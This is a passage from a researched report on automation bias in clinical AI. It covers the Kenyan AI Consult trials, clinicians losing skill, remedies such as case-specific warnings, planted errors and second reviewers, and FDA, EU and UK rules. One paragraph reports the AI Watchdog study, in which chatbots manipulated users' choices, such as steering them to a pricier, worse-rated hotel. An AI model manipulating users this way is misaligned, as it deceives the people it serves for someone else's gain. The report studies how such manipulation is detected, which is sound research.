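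In a later, stricter trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients, most of them with infections or fever. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

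Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the tool, but patients did no better. One reason is that most of these mistakes don't injure anyone. The raters in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, whereas treatment failed for about one patient in 50 in the trial. Many of the patients had illnesses that would pass whatever the clinician prescribed. The trial was also designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect when clinicians often ignore the tool's advice. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

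Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. But even with no injuries attributed to it among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be about one in 1,560, which would be around 250 injuries across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The trial makes a large danger unlikely, but it does not rule out a rate that would matter to a busy health system.

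### Right advice that readers reject

In the studies that allow a comparison, readers rejected correct advice more often than they made mistakes by following wrong advice. Discussions of automation bias, however, focus on readers who accept advice too readily.

| Study | Mistakes left in place despite right advice | Wrong advice that spoiled a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 61 of 171 | 17 of 48 |
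| Küper and colleagues | 1,245 of 1,384 | 82 of 569 |
| Agweyu and colleagues, safety review | 362 visits | 67 visits |

When readers reject more good advice than bad, it is partly because a system that is usually right gives them far more good advice to reject. But a patient is as badly off when a doctor dismisses a correct warning as when the doctor follows a false one. Investigators would also record an injury from a dismissed warning as ordinary human error, so it would not appear in a count of harm from AI.

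The third row comes from Penda's first version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. They judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and that some or all of that advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of them (58%). Good advice removed some or all of a risk in 118 visits, only 22% of the visits where it could have. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

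Clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice over good may be because harmful advice often required no action, while following good advice usually meant changing a plan. The researchers reviewed the cases flagged as major safety concerns and found that many involved the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing would then count as having adopted harmful advice. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 67 mistakes would have happened anyway.

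Clinicians in the trial of the later version were also reluctant to follow the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Timing explains some of this. Korom and colleagues describe clinicians who found it awkward to change a plan they had already told the patient, and others who wrote up the visit after the patient had left to collect the medicine. Clinicians also lost confidence in the first version when it recommended tests or drugs their clinic did not have. Rejecting those suggestions was sensible, but clinicians seem to have also come to distrust advice they could have used.

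In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as clinicians without it. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how their record compared with their peers'. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%.

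On the panel's figures, appropriate red alerts outnumbered unsafe ones by about 22 to one, so pressing clinicians to act on red alerts should do more good than harm. But the same pressure makes it harder to refuse the unsafe ones. A green tick also doesn't rule out an error. Raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red.

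### Losing the skill to check

A reader's ability to catch mistakes may not last. Doctors stay good at diagnosis partly by practicing it, and those who mostly review a program's suggestions get less practice.

The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such software. Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without the software.

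That is a large fall over a few months, and a missed adenoma can become cancer years later. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a shape on a moving image is also a different skill from noticing that a summary makes no sense, and the two may fade at different speeds.

Penda's data suggest that clinicians can also learn from the advice. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first alert in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded alerts but did not display them, and the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool were apparently learning to avoid mistakes before it pointed them out. They may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up, though the fall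 appeared in treatment decisions as well as in the history they recorded. They had the tool throughout, so the results don't show how they would manage without it.

AI Consult comments on a decision the clinician has already written down, so she still has to make one. The colonoscopy software points to growths while the doctor is still looking, which may leave him less reason to search. This difference could explain the opposite results, but nobody has tested it by comparing the two designs on the same task.

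If skill does fade, the usual way of measuring an AI's benefit won't show it. In the pneumonia example, scaled to 1,000 patients, the doctor was right for 750 on her own and 840 with the program, a benefit of 90. Suppose that after some years she would get one in ten of those 750 wrong on her own, while the program and how she relies on it stay the same.

| | Before | After losing skill |
|---|---|---|
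| Doctor right alone | 750 | 675 |
| Right decisions gained from the program | 120 | 159 |
| Right decisions lost to the program | 30 | 27 |
| Doctor right with the program | 840 | 807 |

The program's measured benefit rises from 90 patients to 132, although 33 more patients now get a wrong diagnosis. The doctor also catches fewer of the program's errors. Of the 150 patients it misdiagnoses, she now diagnoses 63 correctly, down from 70. A hospital that looked only at the difference the program makes would conclude that it was becoming more valuable every year.

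## Ways to make the human check work better

Readers can lose the skill to catch errors, so a hospital has to maintain the human check. It can make readers less likely to believe wrong text, make the text easier to check, or have someone else review the decision before it affects the patient. Several of these remedies also make readers less willing to accept correct advice, so reducing automation bias doesn't always make patients safer.

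### Warnings about a particular answer

Putting the same disclaimer under every chatbot answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning that varied from case to case. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could choose to consult. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases.

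One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light. According to the trial's registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the light depends on the average rating. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if the average is higher, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy were 85% and the ratings were 90%, 75% and 60%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

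Reviewers who did not know which doctors had been warned scored the warned doctors 7.6 percentage points higher than the unwarned ones (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the research team's first trial, doctors given flawed recommendations scored 14 points lower than doctors given correct ones, so the warnings might recover about half of that gap. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and different doctors, and the confidence interval includes benefits too small to matter.

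The score covers all six cases, so the physicians may have resisted the wrong recommendations better, accepted the right ones more readily, or both. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show whether adding the light, which needs three extra ratings for every recommendation, works better than the accuracy figure alone.

The light can warn the doctor about a wrong answer only if the rating models rate that answer as doubtful. Suppose each of the three models misses one error in five. If they do so independently, all three will miss 8 errors in 1,000 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, the figure is 200 in 1,000. The true figure is probably in between, because developers train different models on much of the same text, and an outdated guideline can cause the same error in all of them. If all three ratings are confident and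 wrong, their average will be too. The doctor then sees an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis, and may check it less carefully than without a light.

The trial was a poor test of this danger because the researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 could easily disagree with recommendations that it would not have written itself. In a clinic it would be rating its own mistakes, and it would be more likely to approve them. A hospital could use another company's model to do the rating, but the errors that all the models share would remain.

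Warnings can also work outside medicine. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to chatbots that tried to manipulate their choices, for example by steering them to a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. Participants followed the chatbot's recommendation 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time when a short warning appeared beside suspicious messages. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other two. Four in five participants never identified a manipulative message, so the warning seems to have changed their choices without teaching them what to look for. They would probably be no better protected against messages the detector missed.

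### Deciding before seeing the advice

Software can hide its advice until the doctor has recorded her own diagnosis. She then has something to compare the advice with, which should make her less likely to believe a wrong answer.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this method and two others, a button that people had to press to see the advice and a 30-second wait. They asked 199 people online which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to stop and think. Stopping to think raised the share of right answers on these questions from 8% to 27%, a little less than half of the way to the 49% that people got right without any AI. Over all the questions, it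 made no clear difference to accuracy, because people also relied less on the AI when it was right, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out.

A newer experiment had a better result. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to answer before seeing AI advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. The two AI groups chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, six of which came with misleading advice. Trainees who answered first copied the misleading recommendation completely in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, those who answered first did about as well as the group without AI.

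In the closest clinical test, *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eight of them recorded their own findings before they saw the AI's. They then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, who also answered first, were similarly reluctant to change their minds.

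The table shows how often people were right in each study. For the Buçinca study, the figures for right advice are calculated from its other results, and the "thinks first" figures combine its three methods. The veterinary figures cover only the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

| Study | Wrong advice: sees advice first | Wrong advice: thinks first | Right advice: sees advice first | Right advice: thinks first |
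|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 37.3% | 53.5% | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 8% | 27% | about 72% | about 67% |
| *Who Goes First?* | 62% | 66% | 96% | 94% |

Whether thinking first raises overall accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong. In Yan's experiment, it raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by one point when the advice was right, so it raises overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 21% for the Buçinca study and 33% for the veterinary one. These thresholds are very uncertain, because the losses when the advice was right were small and could be due to chance. Yan's results for right advice are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about three. Even so, a hospital whose software is wrong 5% of the time can't assume that thinking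 first will make its doctors more accurate. It might be worth using anyway, because it gives doctors regular practice at diagnosis.

The method also depends on what happens after the doctor answers. If the software passes her diagnosis to the AI, the AI may repeat it, as happened in *From Tool to Teammate*. She may also give up a right answer without looking again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their first reading of a mammogram. Some had noticed something the AI pointed out, but others trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

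In emergencies, software may not need to hide its advice until clinicians have formed their own view. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that clinicians working on time-critical written cases often made initial decisions while information was still coming in, before the AI's recommendation appeared. Adding the recommendation to an AI display of the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions. With record summaries, doctors can hardly form a view first, because they read the summary to form one.

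### Links from a summary to the record

Links are more useful for summaries. When each sentence links to the note it came from, a doctor who doubts a statement can check it without searching hundreds of pages, though she still has to decide to check.

Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, recorded how often doctors opened links from a summary to the original notes. Twenty-nine physicians used the tool to review three complicated patients whose records ran from 997 to 3,050 pages. On average, a review took about 24 minutes, and the physician opened 2.9 links and 8.3 notes. The physicians were therefore willing to look at some of the record, though they may have opened notes to learn more rather than to check the summary. A physician had written most of the summaries, so the participants had less reason to suspect an invented statement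 than they would with AI text. They also worked without interruptions or a time limit, so doctors on a ward would probably open fewer links.

A system can save the reader a click by printing the relevant words from the record beside each statement. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested LLMs instructed to quote their sources word for word and found that the quotes sometimes differ from the source. Ordinary software can catch these errors by searching the source for the quoted words. Checking that an accurate quote supports the statement is harder. For example, "No known allergies" may be an exact quote from a 2019 note written before the patient reacted to penicillin.

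References that an LLM writes from memory are much less useful. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested four models without a search system on 36 rare-disease scenarios, and none gave a PubMed identifier for a relevant paper. One model gave references such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", which matched more than 600 papers. Tracing such a reference took about two to five minutes per claim.

Even perfect links don't help with missing facts. If the summary omits a patient's blood thinner, there is no sentence to link to the cardiologist's letter. The reader may also assume that someone has checked a page full of links. Similarly, the physicians using CORA often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

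### Training and planted errors

Training teaches doctors that AI makes mistakes and how to look for them, so it affects both how readily they believe AI output and how they check it. The doctors in the first Qazi trial had completed 20 hours of training and still did much worse when given flawed recommendations. The doctors in the traffic-light trial were also trained, but they still did better with warnings.

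One reason may be that a doctor can know that an AI makes errors without knowing which answers are wrong. If 95 answers in 100 are right, she may have no reason to doubt the one in front of her. In *AI Watchdog*, participants who learned about manipulation before the conversation followed the chatbot's recommendations about 60% of the time, compared with 71.7% for those who had no preparation, but this difference could be due to chance.

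AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that even after training, people may become less vigilant if the AI rarely makes errors. Airport baggage screening has the same problem, because an officer may check thousands of bags without seeing a weapon. Screening software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then shows the officer whether they caught it.

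A hospital could do the same with AI text. Suppose a doctor reads 20 summaries a day and one in 200 contains a serious error, so she meets a real error about once every ten working days. If the hospital also planted an error in one of every 100 summaries, she would meet about three errors in that time and find out quickly if she had missed a planted one. Earlier research on automated aids found that people catch more failures when failures are more frequent, so planted errors might keep her more alert. But in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians received feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

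Planted errors also let a hospital estimate how often its staff miss real errors, which it normally can't tell because nobody notices the missed ones. If doctors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The hospital could repeat the test each year to see whether its doctors were losing skill. Biro and colleagues used planted errors in this way when they tested physicians on draft messages.

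Planting an error in a real patient's summary is dangerous because the doctor might, for example, read that an allergic patient has no allergies and prescribe penicillin before the software reveals the test. Using old records or invented patients would be safer, but doctors may recognise them and read them more carefully than usual. Doctors would also mostly learn to catch the kinds of error the hospital plants. If it planted only wrong doses, they might become very good at noticing those without getting better at noticing missing facts.

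### A second person

A pharmacist or another doctor can catch a wrong decision after the first reader has made it. This works best if the second person uses a different source of information. In the earlier calculation, one million pieces of advice led to 87.5 injuries. A new pharmacist check that stopped 40% of the remaining wrong decisions would reduce injuries to 52.5. If the pharmacist relied on the same faulty summary as the doctor and stopped only 5%, there would still be about 83 injuries.

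A pharmacist is more likely to catch an error by asking the patient to name her tablets than by comparing the prescription with the summary. Having two doctors read a scan has a similar weakness if both see the AI's suggestion first, because a wrong suggestion can mislead them both. Each doctor may also leave some of the checking to the other.

Two careful readers will not always agree. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians compared individual statements with patients' records and decided whether the record supported them, didn't support them or didn't address them. The clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time on short factual claims taken from AI-written summaries. At that rate, two readers would disagree on three or four claims in a summary with 30 of them, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

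### Alert fatigue and showing less advice

Warnings, forced answers and test errors all interrupt readers. If most interruptions are unnecessary, readers learn to dismiss them, which is called alert fatigue. For example, software may warn that two drugs interact every time a doctor renews a prescription, even if the patient has safely taken both for years. After dismissing this warning many times, the doctor may dismiss one that matters without reading it.

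Case-specific warnings would probably cause more alert fatigue in a hospital than in the Qazi group's trial, where half the recommendations were wrong, because false alarms make up a larger share of warnings when the AI is wrong less often. Suppose a traffic light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations were wrong, 11% of the red lights would be false alarms. If only 5% were wrong, 1,000 recommendations would produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false alarms, so 70% of the red lights would be false alarms. A doctor who came to ignore nine red lights in ten would then respond to only about four of the 40 justified ones.

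Clinicians can also ignore alerts that are mostly right, as they often did with AI Consult's red alerts in Kenya. An article in the Psychiatric Times debate *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* reports that where algorithmic scoring is compulsory, clinicians describe alarm fatigue within 30 days and click through warnings by reflex. The article argues against such a requirement, so it may overemphasise the problem.

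Less intrusive designs may avoid some of this. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviewed changes that didn't interrupt clinicians' work, such as better default orders and more visible information. Nineteen of the 24 improved care. But the changes mostly encouraged good habits with drugs and laboratory tests, which is easier than helping a doctor notice an unexpected error.

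The software can also give information without telling the reader what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of advice appeared only as a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI. The flag left more of the judgement to the reader, so readers might also make less use of correct advice given this way.

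Another option is to show advice only when it is likely to help. As a hypothetical example of how the advice would change a specialist's decisions, suppose she sees 800 familiar cases and 200 unfamiliar ones, and relies on the AI as much as the physicians using CORA did.

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| She is wrong and the AI right | 16 | 30 |
| She is right and the AI wrong | 48 | 12 |
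| Right decisions gained | 10 | 19 |
| Right decisions lost | 17 | 4 |

If the clinician sees advice on every case, she makes about eight more correct decisions overall. If she sees it only on unfamiliar cases, she makes 15 more and has 800 fewer recommendations to check. But it is hard to know which cases are unfamiliar before anyone has diagnosed them. A rare disease can look like a common cough, so she may get no advice when she most needs a second opinion. She may also take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, and make an error of omission.

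People differ, just as cases do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that people who enjoy mental effort gain more from being made to think first. Software could adapt to this, but the same doctor may respond very differently in the morning than when tired at the end of a shift.

### The time that checking takes

Hospitals often buy AI to save time, and checking its output reduces that saving. In *VeriFact*, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements against patients' records, with three clinicians checking each statement, which works out to about 2.4 minutes per check. At this rate, checking a summary with 30 statements would take 73 minutes, about three times as long as the physicians in the study by Emén and colleagues spent on an entire review. A doctor with good links to the records would probably be faster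 and would not need to check every statement, but she would also have to look for missing facts, which the 2.4 minutes do not cover.

The time saved may also go to the wrong people. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticising the AI, while junior clinicians used it to speed up their analysis. The study had only 16 clinicians, so this may not be typical. But if juniors are generally faster because they check less, a hospital that measures only speed will conclude that the tool works best for its least experienced doctors.

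Suppose an AI summary saves a doctor 15 minutes for each of 12 patients, or three hours a day. If she checks three important facts per patient, at 2.4 minutes per fact, the checks take almost an hour and a half, and she still saves about as much time. But if the hospital has already filled all three hours with extra appointments, she has no time to check, and the saving that persuaded the hospital to buy the tool depends on her trusting the summaries.

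Whether the checks are worth an hour and a half depends on which facts she checks. If one summary in 20 has an error in those three facts, she will spend nearly two and a half hours for each error she finds. That is a lot of time for correcting the date of an old operation, but not for discovering before a biopsy that a patient takes a blood thinner. A hospital could therefore require a check of allergies and blood thinners before a risky prescription or procedure, schedule time for it, and let the doctor decide what else to verify.

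## Laws and liability rules that rely on the human reader

American law often doesn't require developers of medical software to show that doctors check the AI text it produces. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell this software without the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewing it first, largely because a clinician is supposed to be able to check its recommendations.

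### The American exemption

Under the U.S. Code, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria, numbered here as the FDA numbers them.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
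3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, "so that it is not the intent" that they rely primarily on any of them when deciding about a patient.

Much of the software from the experiments on deference fails the first criterion. Programs that analyze mammograms or images of skin lesions are devices, and so is software that diagnoses an irregular heartbeat from an electrocardiogram, even if it outputs only a line of text. The exemption mainly benefits software that works from written notes, single test results and guidelines, which is also the material LLMs handle best.

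Congress based the fourth criterion on what the software enables and what its maker intends, so a product could meet it even if no doctor ever opened the sources behind a recommendation.

As a safeguard, the statute lets the FDA bring exempt software back under device regulation if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider, among other factors, whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the advice, but this factor again does not cover whether professionals actually review it. The agency could cite experiments on deference as evidence, but it would struggle to cite injuries because so few can be traced.

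### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA has issued guidance, which is not legally binding, on how it interprets the four criteria. It published a new version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

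The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. The 2022 version, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics as *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, treated a specific diagnosis or treatment as a directive that failed the third criterion, and even a disease risk score failed. The FDA cited automation bias, reasoning that clinicians would be more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than one from a list. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) objected that the agency was adding a major limitation to Congress's broad exemption.

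The FDA still says that a specific output fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic, and software that gives one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate.

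That gap matters because the software may be wrong about the alternatives. If it mistakes a clot in the lung for pneumonia and rates every other diagnosis as highly improbable, it will show the doctor only pneumonia, when the doctor needed to see at least one other possibility.

The 2026 version also drops the warning that single answers encourage automation bias. The evidence for that warning was weaker than it seemed. When GPT-4 was wrong, a list of five diagnoses misled the radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues more often than a single diagnosis did, although the comparison rested on a handful of cases. A rule based on the number of options therefore predicts readers' responses poorly, but the FDA did not replace it with a better one. The remaining passage on automation bias cites a single 2004 conference paper about urgent decisions.

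Urgent uses remain outside the exemption. They failed the third and fourth criteria in 2022 and now fail only the fourth, but the change has little practical effect because software must meet all four. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the correction of 29 January removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the text on the third criterion.

The FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of products. It will tolerate software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device. The FDA will also tolerate software that sorts patients with chronic back pain into a care pathway, but software that does this for back pain after an accident is a device.

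These examples define urgency by the patient's condition rather than by how much time the doctor has. Software can still qualify when the doctor using it has ten minutes for a 180-page record or is signing her twentieth note of the day, even though she may have no more chance to check its output than a colleague in an emergency.

### Summaries and advice to patients

The FDA says that patient summaries, such as discharge papers, meet the third criterion. In a new example, software turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to review, revise and finalise. The radiologist can compare the draft with images they have already seen, but a doctor reading a summary of the record of a patient they don't know has no such knowledge to compare it with.

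The guidance also recommends that software tell the clinician when expected input is missing. In the invented biopsy case, such a warning might have helped if the cardiologist's letter had never reached the software, but not if the software received the letter and left the blood thinner out of the summary.

The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. For example, the FDA classes a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose as a device. The insulin program described at the beginning would need to follow device rules even though it only showed the dose on a phone.

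In principle, then, lay readers have more protection than doctors. But whether a product is a device depends on its intended purpose, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can look beyond such a statement and consider how a company markets a product, but it chooses not to enforce device rules for some low-risk patient software. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that consumer generative AI tools were multiplying, while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

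### Applying the fourth criterion to an LLM

The FDA's guidance recommends that clinicians be able to review several kinds of information, though it does not discuss LLMs. An LLM product can supply some kinds better than others.

| Information for the clinician | What an LLM product can provide |
|---|---|
| Which patient information the software used | A list of the documents it received, though not a reliable account of which facts affected the answer |
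| What data the software learned from | Usually a general description, because the training text is vast and developers disclose little of it |
| How well it performed in tests | Test results, which may not apply after the developer changes the model |
| Sources for the recommendation | Links to guidelines or studies, if the product searches for them |
| How the reasoning applies to this patient | A written explanation, which may omit what actually led to the answer |

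One of the FDA's examples suggests that many LLM products would count as devices. In the example, a hypothetical program suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on a written report and the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and has published a summary of its performance. The FDA still considers it a device because clinicians cannot see exactly what information it used, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which variables most influenced the advice. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) likewise concludes that developers of "black-box" LLMs should expect device oversight.

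A developer could answer that a doctor can judge a recommendation without understanding the model. If the software shows the relevant patient facts and guideline passage side by side, she can judge whether the recommended treatment follows from them, as she would if a colleague had suggested it. This argument is possible because the FDA allows alternative approaches if the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

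CORA, the dermatology system tested by Chanda and colleagues, worked roughly this way. Physicians in the study had to read and rate its passages, which is more than the fourth criterion requires, but they still often abandoned correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. In ordinary practice, doctors might not read the passages at all.

The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. A test with planted errors could measure how many errors clinicians catch when the sources are available, but the guidance sets no minimum detection rate, so a product whose users catch one error in ten could qualify if the information was available to them.

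### A scale for generative AI

The FDA began asking broader questions in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. It presented the paper as a way to gather views, not as a change of policy.

The paper outlines a possible way to rate risk on two scales. One is how severe the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The other is the software's activity. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four levels of activity: giving information that directs no action, giving information that directs an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A heart risk score would be at the first level, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care would be at the second.

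Developers could not make output less directive just by changing a few words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA considers output more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". This is a better test than counting options, since readers can act on a sentence that contains no instruction.

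The activity scale is still a poor measure of how likely a reader is to catch an error. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to ISO 14971's probability and severity of harm, with probability rising as software becomes more autonomous and oversight decreases. The summary that left out apixaban directed no action, so it would probably be at the lowest activity level, even though its reader had almost no way to notice the omission. The severity scale could raise the summary's rating, but only if the assessor considered what a missing fact might lead to.

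Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, but raises the possibility of testing them more like medical schools test doctors. The FDA's announcement describes laboratory-style benchmarks followed by "clinical confirmation" that a device performs as intended. Lenz lists studies with real patient inputs and standardised patients among the possible methods. Such tests could reveal the reader's mistakes as well as the software's.

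The discussion paper also covers systems that carry out several steps or use other tools by themselves. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asks whether more oversight is needed when people have fewer chances to review what a system does. The same question could apply to display-only software whose readers could review the output but rarely do.

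### European and British rules

European law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health. If they could cause death or irreversible harm, it is in class III, the highest class, which also includes some implants.

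The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or ignore that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

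Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since even the AI-trained doctors in the first Qazi trial did much worse with flawed recommendations. Article 26 is more practical because it requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives its doctors no time to check would find it harder to argue that it supports them. Article 14 goes further for remote identification by face or other biometric features, generally requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it sets no such rule for a diagnosis.

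The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties for hospitals and developers. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. If that became law, Article 14 would affect most medical AI only through any similar requirements the Commission added to the device rules.

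Britain has no general AI act, and its medical device rules date from 2002. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how those rules apply to AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* says that detailed provisions for AI would help to fill possible gaps. It lists patient harm and a false sense of security, which it equates with automation bias, among the possible effects of hallucinations in clinical use. Its recommended safeguards include grounding AI in verified data and human oversight, which automation bias makes less reliable.

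### Whether the reader's decision breaks the chain

Regulators control what a company may sell, and courts decide who pays when someone is injured. A company that sells display-only AI can argue in four steps that it did not legally cause the injury.

1. The text could not injure anyone by itself.
2. The reader was free to reject it.
3. When someone freely chooses to act, that choice becomes the cause of what follows.
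4. The reader is therefore responsible for the injury, and the company is not.

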